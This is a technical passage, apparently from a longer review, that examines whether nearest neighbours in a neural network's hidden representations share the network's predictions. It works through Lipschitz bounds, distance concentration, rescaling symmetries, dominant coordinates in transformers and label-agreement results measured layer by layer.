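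A class ranked below the runner-up can determine the safe radius. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse, so cat leads dog by 1.0 and horse by 1.9. If the constants for these gaps are 2 and 10, the label cannot change to dog within a distance of 0.5 or to horse within 0.19, so the safe radius is 0.19.

A simpler version uses one constant $L$ for the whole vector of logits. A gap is the difference of two logits, so it can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L d$, and the label is safe within

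$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this guarantee, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that it is the best possible given only $L$ and the logits, because some function with the same constant and logits reaches a tie exactly at that distance. Knowing more about $g_l$ can improve the guarantee. At the last hidden layer, $g_l$ is often a single linear map with one weight vector $w_c$ per class, so the constant for the gap between logits $y$ and $j$ is exactly $\|w_y - w_j\|$. Then $r$ is the exact distance to the nearest point where the label could change, and computing it takes very little computation.

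A large margin alone does not make a label stable. A margin of 10 with a gap constant of 1,000 gives a safe radius of 0.01, while a margin of 1 with a constant of 2 gives 0.5. Brau and colleagues likewise note that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin at an example than a network built for stability, yet lose it over a far shorter distance. The network's confidence about the query therefore does not alone make a neighbour a safer explanation.

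The same constants also limit how far the class probabilities can move. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2, correcting the value of 1 in earlier literature. So if the logits can move by at most $Ld$, the vector of class probabilities can move by at most $Ld/2$.

### A nearest neighbour with a different label

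Consider a network with two classes, cat and dog, and a hidden representation of just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its later layers compute the gap between the cat logit and the dog logit as

$$s = 10\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2.$$

The network predicts "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The stored set contains two examples, A and B:

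| | Representation | Distance to query | Logit gap $s$ | Probability of "cat" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.05, 0) | – | 0.5 | 0.62 | cat |
| A | (−0.05, 0) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | dog |
| B | (0.05, 3) | 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | cat |

A nearest-neighbour search returns A, since B is thirty times as far from the query. But the network labels A "dog", while it gives B the same label as the query and a probability more similar to the query's.

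The constant of $s$ is $\sqrt{10^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 10$, so the query's safe radius is about $0.5/10 = 0.05$. A lies at twice that distance, where the guarantee no longer applies. B lies at sixty times the safe radius but still gets the same label, because the radius is based on the direction in which $s$ changes fastest, while moving towards B changes only $h_2$, which raises $s$ by just 0.1 per unit. A neighbour outside the safe radius may therefore have either label, and the only way to find out which is to compute its output.

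This example also satisfies two of the three premises: the representation is complete, and the later layers are a linear function with a modest constant. The inference fails because the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, and it needed to be closer than 0.05.

Between the query and A, the label changes and the probability of "cat" falls by 0.245. This is close to the largest fall possible at that distance, which is $10 \times 0.1/4 = 0.25$, using the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 given by Luo and colleagues. But a label can change without a large change in the output, as swapping logits of 2.0 and 1.9 showed earlier.

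By contrast, an example at (0.5, 0) has a gap of 5 and a 0.993 probability of "cat". It shares the original query's label, but its probability differs from the query's by 0.37, more than A's does.

### Constants in deep networks

The constant takes one line to calculate in the two-dimensional example, but for a deep network the usual approach is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1 L_2$. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Together, the later layers therefore have a constant of at most the product of their spectral norms.

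Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated such bounds for AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers after the one used in the neighbour search shows how the guarantee depends on the choice of layer. The last column assumes a logit margin of 5, and the first row leaves out AlexNet's normalization layers, which have their own constants.

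| Where the search compares vectors | Bound for the later layers | Guaranteed safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 793,000 | 0.0000045 |
| After the fifth convolutional layer | 49.9 | 0.07 |
| After the first fully connected layer | 16 | 0.22 |
| After the second fully connected layer | 4 | 0.88 |

A distance of 0.5 falls inside the guarantee at the last hidden layer but far outside it two layers earlier. Distances at different layers are not in the same units. For example, multiplying a ReLU layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would change the distances without changing any output. So a neighbour at distance 2 in one layer is not necessarily a worse match than one at distance 1 in another. Dividing each distance by the safe radius at its layer gives a fairer comparison, if the radii are reasonably accurate.

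For most deep networks, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound on how much the layers together can stretch the difference between two vectors. The bound is reached only if every layer stretches the same difference by its maximum amount, but the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer shrinks. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

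Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with measured slopes. They trained a small network to separate three classes of points in a plane, where they could check the slope almost everywhere. The product bound was 389, while the steepest slope they found at a million points was 144. For ResNet50, a much deeper image network, the product bound exceeded the steepest slope they measured on ImageNet photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude. The measured slope is only a lower estimate of the constant, but when they searched blends of the images with the steepest slopes, the slopes less than doubled. The true sensitivity around realistic images is therefore probably much closer to the measured slope than to the product bound.

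*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so in the worst case every known method takes impractically long on large networks. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product of spectral norms is "overly conservative" but arguably still the most popular bound for large networks.

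Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The token vectors determine both the attention weights and the values that those weights multiply, so the output can change faster and faster as the vectors grow. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modifies the architecture to obtain a finite bound. Its 145-million-parameter language model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly with a bound below 10, but matching an ordinary model's 39.4% raised the bound to $10^{264}$. A safe radius based on that bound would be too small to be useful. However, the model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so it was operating far from the worst case.

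A huge bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is unstable. Szegedy and colleagues note that although small bounds rule out a changed label nearby, large ones don't show that there is one. If a neighbour lies outside a guaranteed radius of 0.0000045, the predictions may or may not match.

The argument works better for networks built for stability. Brau and colleagues describe several ways of constraining every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The layers after any given layer then also have a combined constant of at most 1, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ at any layer. If training doesn't produce large margins, this distance will be close to zero. The loss of accuracy varies. Newhouse and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 15.2 on its constant that was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8,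 although both classified only about 45% of images correctly.

The slope also tends to be steepest near the boundaries between classes, where stability matters most. Khromov and Singh observed this in a small network. The margin is smallest there too, so the safe radius of a borderline query, which is the margin divided by the slope, is small for both reasons. A network whose output changes slowly on average may therefore still give a borderline query and its neighbour different labels.

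### The nearest example may be far away

Even when the safe radius is known exactly, the nearest neighbour may lie outside it, because a plain $k$-nearest search always returns the closest stored examples, however far away they are. A search that uses the distance threshold $\tau$ of Dasgupta and colleagues can return nothing, which is the right result when no stored example is close enough.

The problem tends to get worse as vectors get longer. Suppose each coordinate of every vector is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared difference between two vectors in one coordinate has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Over $n$ coordinates, the squared distance therefore has a mean of $2n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8n}$:

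- With 3 coordinates, the squared distance is typically $6 \pm 4.9$, so distances range from about 1.0 to 3.3.
- With 300 coordinates, it is typically $600 \pm 49$, so distances range from about 23.5 to 25.5.

Distances between random points become more alike as dimensions increase, which is called distance concentration. In 3 dimensions, distances at the far end of the range are about three times those at the near end, but in 300 dimensions they are only 8% greater. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plotted 10,000 distances between such points in 300 dimensions and found none below 20. If predictions were sure to be similar only within a distance of 1, none of those pairs would be close enough, though every query would still have a nearest neighbour.

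Storing more examples does little to bring the nearest one closer. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) places 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The median distance from a random query to its nearest point is 1.97, compared with an average of 2.87 between two points, so the nearest of 10,000 points is only about a third closer than a random one. A ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions has a volume of about $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$, so the cube would need about 6 trillion points before we could expect one within distance 1 of a query.

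Because concentration makes all the distances nearly equal, a little noise can also change which example ranks first. A point slightly nearer the centre of the data than the rest can become a "hub", a neighbour of many queries even though it is far from all of them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, using 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. They counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They found hubs when they measured ordinary distances between the models' internal vectors, including the last-token vectors that one would use to retrieve similar texts. The same few texts could therefore be retrieved as the "explanation" for hundreds of unrelated predictions.

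Real representations are not random noise, though, and the theory is easy to overstate. *High-dimensional p-norms* (2013) points out that for a fixed number of points, the absolute gap between the nearest and the farthest need not vanish as the dimension grows. In the calculation above, distances vary by roughly 1 either way in both cases, and only the relative difference shrinks. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that a query can reliably find its true nearest neighbour under noise even as the relative difference goes to zero, if the signal grows fast enough with the dimension. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which weakens the effect considerably. Nielsen and colleagues did not find concentration in every case they examined.

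So a 2,048-number representation may have meaningful neighbours, in the sense that the nearest example resembles the query more than others do. But we can infer that the network's outputs for the two are similar only if the distance between them is also small compared with the safe radius. A neighbour that is clearly the closest of a million examples can still be too far away.

### Continuity and what it guarantees

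The scores of an ordinary network are a continuous function of its hidden representation, so small changes in the representation produce small changes in the scores. It seems to follow that close neighbours must have similar predictions, and one could object that there is therefore no need to worry about constants.

Continuity guarantees that, for any tolerance, the scores change by less than that tolerance within some distance of the query. But it sets no minimum for that distance, which could be 0.05 for one query and 0.000001 for another. The gap $s = 10h_1 + 0.1h_2$ is continuous everywhere, yet example A gets a different label from the query. The objection would succeed if the stored set could grow until it filled the space around the query, because the nearest neighbour would then eventually fall inside any radius greater than zero. But that might take a very large number of examples,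 as the 50-dimensional cube shows.

The predicted label stays constant on either side of a decision boundary and jumps when the representation crosses it. Because of this discontinuity, Brau and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition only to a classifier's scores, never to its labels. At the boundary, two classes tie and the margin is zero, so there is no safe radius within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

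Identical full-layer representations still guarantee identical outputs, provided the later layers involve no randomness. The Lipschitz inequality also implies that if two inputs have logits that differ by $D$, their full-layer representations must be at least $D/L$ apart. However, the network can give the same label to representations that are far apart, as it does with the query and B.

A neighbour inside the safe radius always gets the same predicted label as the query, but that label may be wrong. If the network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", it will also label every example within the safe radius "cat", including any correctly captioned photographs of dogs.

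## Why ordinary distance can measure the wrong differences

In the two-dimensional example, A was much closer to the query than B but had a different label. Euclidean distance counts a step of length 1 the same in every direction, but the later layers may amplify a step in one direction a hundred times as much as a step in another, or cancel it.

### The Jacobian of the later layers

Let $\delta = h_l(x_i) - h_l(x)$ be the difference between a neighbour's representation and the query's, and write $h$ for the query's representation. If $\delta$ is small, the change in the output is approximately

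$$g_l(h + \delta) - g_l(h) \approx J\,\delta.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers at the query. Its entry in row $c$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $c$ changes as activation $i$ increases. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the same approximation to a language model's hidden state and its output probabilities.

In the two-dimensional example, the output is the logit gap $s = 10h_1 + 0.1h_2$, so $J = (10,\ 0.1)$. Moving from the query to A gives $\delta = (-0.1,\ 0)$ and changes the gap by $J\delta = -1$. Moving from the query to B gives $\delta = (0,\ 3)$ and changes the gap by 0.3. A step along $h_1$ changes the gap a hundred times as much as an equally long step along $h_2$.

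The formula is exact in this example because the later layers are linear. In a ReLU network, it is also exact if the later layers keep the same on/off pattern all the way from the query to the neighbour. Otherwise the slopes change along the way, and the exact change in output depends on their average over the straight line between the two representations:

$$g_l(h+\delta) - g_l(h) = \left(\int_0^1 J(h + t\,\delta)\,dt\right)\delta.$$

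Suppose the output is flat for the first half of the line from the query to the neighbour and rises steeply over the second half. The Jacobian at the query is then zero, which wrongly suggests that the neighbour has the same output as the query.

Rounding errors can also make the Jacobian unreliable for extremely small differences. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) disturbed language-model activations in different directions and measured how the disturbances grew from layer to layer. The Jacobian broadly predicted which directions would produce more growth when the disturbances were large, but microscopic disturbances grew by similar amounts in every direction. This is unlikely to matter much for neighbours, since two different inputs usually differ by far more than a rounding error.

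### Differences that the final layer ignores

Write the final linear layer of a classifier as $z = Wh + b$. Its null space is the set of all vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to the representation leaves every logit unchanged, because

$$W(h + v) + b = Wh + b.$$

If a network's cat logit is $h_1 - h_2$ and its dog logit is $h_2 - h_1$, the null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1), because adding the same number to both activations changes neither logit.

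| | Representation | Distance to query | Cat logit | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | – | 1 | −1 |
| Example C | (7, 6) | 7.07 | 1 | −1 |
| Example D | (1.4, 1.6) | 0.85 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

C has exactly the same output as the query, but D is much closer and the network gives it a different label.

With $n$ activations and $C$ classes, the null space has at least $n - C$ dimensions, so for a ten-class network with 512 activations before its last layer, it has at least 502. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so at most nine independent directions can affect them. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves a general version of this limit. For a network with a single yes-or-no output, *Concept frustration* (2026) derives a formula in which only the direction in which the logit rises fastest matters locally.

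If the difference between two representations pointed in a random direction in those 512 dimensions, on average 98% of the squared distance would come from components that don't affect the probabilities. Trained representations aren't random, so the share may be far smaller in practice, but the definition of Euclidean distance doesn't ensure that it is.

A language model has many more possible next tokens than activations, so the dimensions alone don't guarantee that its final layer has a null space. Moving the activations in most directions may still barely change the output. Before the last layer, the directions that make $J\delta$ zero can also differ between queries, and a direction that has no effect close to a query may change the output farther away.

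### Rescaling a hidden unit

Distances between representations also depend on how large a network happens to make each activation, which need not affect its output. A ReLU unit computes

$$h_i = \max(0,\ w \cdot u + b),$$

where $u$ is the previous layer's output. It contributes $v_i h_i$ to a unit in the next layer, where $v_i$ is an outgoing weight. Choose any positive number $\alpha$. Multiplying the incoming weights $w$ and the bias $b$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the activation by $\alpha$, and dividing the outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels this:

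$$\frac{v_i}{\alpha}\,(\alpha h_i) = v_i h_i.$$

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how combining such changes across all hidden units produces a family of networks that compute the same function.

In the two-dimensional example, multiply $h_1$ by 100 and reduce its weight from 10 to 0.1. The logit gap becomes $s = 0.1h_1 + 0.1h_2$, with these results:

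| | Original representation | Original distance | Rescaled representation | Rescaled distance | Logit gap in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.05, 0) | – | (5, 0) | – | 0.5 |
| A | (−0.05, 0) | **0.1** | (−5, 0) | 10 | −0.5 |
| B | (0.05, 3) | 3 | (5, 3) | **3** | 0.8 |

B is now the nearest neighbour, although no output has changed. The order reverses at any factor above 30. (ReLU activations can't be negative, but adding 1 to every original $h_1$ and subtracting 10 from the gap would make them all non-negative without affecting any distance or output.)

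The two networks would give identical answers to every possible input. Yet a neighbour search would explain the same "cat" prediction in one network with an example that both networks call "dog", and in the other with an example that both call "cat". The networks' internal workings differ only in the units of one activation, much as a length in metres differs from the same length in centimetres. That difference seems too superficial to justify different explanations, even if, as a defender of the method could argue, an explanation should describe a network's internal workings.

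*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) observes that this symmetry lets one rescale activation distances "essentially at will". Multiplying every unit in a layer by the same factor preserves the order of the neighbours, but unequal factors can change it. For ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that the function determines all the parameters except for these positive factors and the order of the units, which does not affect distances.

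Using a different activation function doesn't solve the problem. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that duplicating a unit can have a similar effect. If several copies replace a unit, with its outgoing weights divided among them, the network's output stays the same, but the unit counts once per copy in the squared distance. In the original example, 900 copies of the first unit would put A as far from the query as B. Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero also changes distances without changing outputs.

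Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with small ReLU networks that solve XOR, where the output should be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They compared the networks' internal geometry using tables of dot products between the representations of different inputs. Two enlarged networks that computed the same function could have almost uncorrelated tables, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones.

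### Whether training chooses sensible scales

One could object that the argument describes contrived networks, because nobody normally trains a network and then multiplies one unit by 100. On this view, training settles on scales that reflect how much each unit matters.

Weight decay gives this objection some force. It is a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a unit's incoming weights have length $a$ and its outgoing weights have length $c$, rescaling the unit by $\alpha$ makes its share of the penalty

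$$\alpha^2a^2 + \frac{c^2}{\alpha^2},$$

which is smallest when $\alpha a = c/\alpha$, so that the incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths. Weight decay thus favours particular scales even when the output has no preference.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the incoming weights have length 0.1 for the first unit and 10 for the second. The outgoing weights are 10 and 0.1. Minimizing the penalty multiplies the first activation by 10 and the second by 0.1, so all four lengths become 1. A is then at distance 1 from the query and B at distance 0.3. These distances equal the sizes of the changes in the logit gap, so the objection succeeds for this network.

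Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, minimizing the squared weights without changing the function leaves only one possible table of dot products, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. All the XOR solutions they analysed meet these conditions, so a preference for small weights can determine distances in these networks that could otherwise be arbitrary.

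However, ordinary training trades weight decay off against accuracy and need not reach this minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks. Unique scales can also be wrong for comparing predictions. In the earlier network with logits $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$, if we multiply the two activations by $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length $\sqrt{\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2}$. The first step changes neither logit, while the second raises one logit by 2 and lowers the other by 2. These steps therefore have the same Euclidean length whatever scales we choose for the individual units, even though they affect the logits differently.

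Standardizing the activations, as Rajani and colleagues do, is a better answer to the rescaling argument. Multiplying a unit's activations by 100 also multiplies their standard deviation by 100, so the standardized activations stay the same. But standardization gives every unit's activations the same spread, even if the later layers don't use that unit. Layer normalization, which many transformers apply between layers, helps less. It brings each token's vector to a standard scale, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If a linear layer follows, its weights can cancel any change in those constants, so the relative scales of the coordinates are still arbitrary.

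Cosine similarity is just as vulnerable to unequal scaling. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study this in simple recommender systems, which represent each user and item as a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 for every film and dividing it by 10 for every user leaves every prediction unchanged. But the films' vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way, instead of the first, gives −0.98.

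Steck and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the training penalty. Penalizing only the product of the user and item matrices does not fix their scales. In an extreme case, one valid choice of scales makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. Penalizing the two matrices separately, which resembles weight decay, makes the similarities unique. They compared these options on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, using vectors of 50 numbers. Three rescalings of the same model gave very different similarities between items.

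They leave open whether the unique similarities are the best in practice. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers may receive different penalties. The results of Theiss and colleagues support this for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Researchers would need to measure how much the scales that training produces distort distances in larger models.

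### A few dominant dimensions in transformers

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined the transformer language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 activations per token. They ran an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia through each model and computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Because cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed.

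In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity of 0.981. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average. The largest contribution from any one coordinate was 3.1% in Word2Vec and 10.5% in GloVe, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector.

In XLNet's last layer, for example, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squares of those 767 coordinates add up to about 455, compared with $180^2 = 32{,}400$ for the large one. If the large coordinate were always 180, two tokens whose other coordinates were unrelated would have a cosine similarity of about $32{,}400/32{,}855 = 0.99$. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) gives the same explanation for the high similarity of certain vectors in image models.

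A large coordinate that never changes would raise all the similarities without affecting which tokens are closest, and it would not affect Euclidean distance. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether the dominant coordinates affected the differences between pairs. After they removed one coordinate, similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original similarities in XLNet's last layer, and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. Removing a single coordinate can thus almost completely change which tokens count as similar.

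To see whether these coordinates mattered as much to the output, they set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's word predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. In all four models, the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text, so a neighbour search could match punctuation or position instead of whatever determined the prediction.

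Newer work also finds dominant coordinates, but their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds the extreme values in a few fixed coordinates, mainly for tokens at the start of the text and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values persist through the middle layers and diminish in the last ones.

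*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) qualifies the claim that these coordinates hardly matter. It finds that many modern models have last-layer coordinates with extreme values for most inputs, and shows that these coordinates generally help the model predict frequent words. But a coordinate that does this for nearly every input can still explain little about why the model made one prediction rather than another.

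Standardization reduces the problem. It made cosine similarities agree better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, except the early layers of BERT. But better agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee better agreement with the model's own outputs. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular text encoder.

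### Equal distances with unequal effects

A more direct test is to move an activation the same distance in different directions and measure how much the output changes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer updates. They changed the activations entering layer 6 for about 2 million tokens of web text and recorded the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

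Moving a real activation in completely random directions changed the predictions least. Moving it in directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations changed them more, and moving it towards another real activation changed them most.

The comparison grew out of a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a limited number of features. An earlier experiment on GPT-2 small replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random point did, which suggested that the autoencoders' errors were unusually harmful.

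Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap, but it mostly disappeared when they replaced the random directions with more realistic ones, because the random directions had unusually little effect. The results varied between layers. The reconstruction errors are also far from random, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation.

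The result for moves towards another real activation is the most relevant to neighbour retrieval, because $\delta = h_l(x_i) - h_l(x)$ is such a move. Lee and Heimersheim attribute much of the effect of these moves to the term $-h_l(x)$, which removes part of the original activation. A test that adds random noise and finds little change in the output may therefore underestimate how much the output differs between a query and its neighbours. Lee and Heimersheim compared random pairs of activations, though, and the difference between a query and a close neighbour may behave differently.

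Ignoring vector length, as cosine similarity does, doesn't solve the problem either. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in an activation's direction with changes in its length that move it the same Euclidean distance. At a distance of 1, changing the direction raised the model's prediction loss 42.9 times as much as changing the length. At distances of 10 or more, the average ratio fell to 1.69. On a test of grammar, however, changes in length reduced accuracy far more than changes in direction. The relative importance of direction and length therefore depends on which outputs one measures.

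Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measured the inequality between directions using the Jacobian. For a small difference $\delta$, and with $J$ as the Jacobian of the logits, their formula for the change in the output distribution is equivalent to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big) J\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the vector of output probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. For the two-class example, the formula reduces to half of $p(1-p)(J\delta)^2$, with $p$ as the probability of "cat". It gives 0.118 for A and 0.011 for B, close to the exact values of 0.122 and 0.010. By this measure, the nearer example differs from the query about twelve times as much.

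*The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that activations can be close in Euclidean distance but differ greatly in their effect on predictions, or the reverse, but it doesn't measure this. Wang and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of equal steps, measured by KL divergence, fell by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred of 768 directions. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, a step in one of the weak directions would have to be about 1,000 times as long as a step in the strongest to have the same effect. Estimates of how many directions matter substantially ranged from 2% to 17% of the total, or roughly 15 to 130.

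The corresponding figure was below 0.2% of 4,096 directions in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. However, Wang and colleagues calculated it from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so it couldn't have exceeded about 1.2%. The directions were less unequal in the deepest layers they tested, where the ratio between the strongest and weakest of those 50 fell by a factor of 3 in Llama and 40 in Qwen.

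Ignoring these differences had a smaller effect in practice than the extremes suggest. Wang and colleagues shifted activations to make a model favour one verb form over another, such as "runs" over "run", while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. In the median case, treating every direction equally caused 1.3 times as much disturbance as accounting for the differences in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times as much in Llama and 2.5 times as much in Qwen. Real differences between inputs may also combine strong and weak directions, so the million-to-one ratio between the extremes doesn't imply an equally large error for a typical neighbour.

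### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that the effect of changing an activation depends on its starting point as well as the direction of the change. They recorded the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, giving $a$ and $b$. They ran the first prompt again, replacing $a$ with $a + t(b - a)$ for 50 values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the model's final representation moved.

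For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the result barely changed at first, jumped partway along and then levelled off. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activations lie in stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, separated by narrow boundaries where the output changes quickly.

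Tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts showed sharper jumps in larger models and in models with more training. Untrained models changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar patterns in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

A query and its neighbour may have matching outputs even when they are far apart, provided they lie in the same region, while a much shorter distance can produce a large change if it crosses a boundary. The Jacobian at the query is little help in predicting this change, because it describes the flat area around the query and not the boundary farther away. In this case, the average slope along the line from the query to the neighbour differs most from the slope at the query.

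The regions also give some reason to trust neighbours. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds that artificial activations lack the flat surroundings of real ones. Neighbours are real examples, so they should be more likely than arbitrary points to lie well inside a region. But Janiak and colleagues changed only the last token's activation and kept the rest of the first prompt, whereas a query and its neighbour usually differ at other positions too.

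Moving activations the same distance can also have different effects at different layers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports 72 cases in which activations from a disturbed run of a language model were shifted towards those from a clean run. Within each case, the shift had the same length at all six layers tested. It improved the model's margin by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, about twenty times as much (0.465) at layer 54, and slightly less than that (0.417) at layer 56.

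## How often neighbours share the model's prediction, layer by layer

The mathematics does not determine whether a particular neighbour shares the query's prediction, but researchers can count how often it does. They usually measure label agreement, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the predicted label.

### Label agreement on digits and photographs

Yadav and Chaudhuri measured how often neighbours share the model's prediction using MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they also used in their removal experiment. They took 1,000 test images from each dataset, split equally among the ten classes, and found each image's nearest training image by cosine distance at several layers. The MNIST network was a small custom model, and the CIFAR-10 network was a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer.

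| Dataset | Layer | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First convolution | 0.962 |
| MNIST | Second convolution, after pooling | 0.977 |
| MNIST | Third convolution | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Fourth convolution, after pooling | 0.983 |
| MNIST | First fully connected layer | 0.995 |
| MNIST | Second fully connected layer | 0.997 |
| MNIST | Last layer | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 0.328 |
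| CIFAR-10 | After the three main blocks | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | After the final pooling | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 0.881 |

Agreement rises with depth on both datasets. A random training image would agree about 10% of the time. The first convolution on CIFAR-10 does better than that, but its neighbours have a different label for two queries in three. The final step on CIFAR-10, from 0.877 to 0.881, is a difference of four images, well within sampling error, and about one query in eight still has a neighbour with a different label. In a standard Wide-ResNet, the layer after the final pooling produces the logits, so the last row probably compares outputs rather than hidden activations.

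Yadav and Chaudhuri reason that as agreement approaches 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier comes to approximate the whole network. But the MNIST figures are weak evidence that the neighbours reflect how the network works. Two unrelated classifiers that are each 98% accurate must agree on at least 96% of images, and digits are easy enough for many methods to reach 98%.

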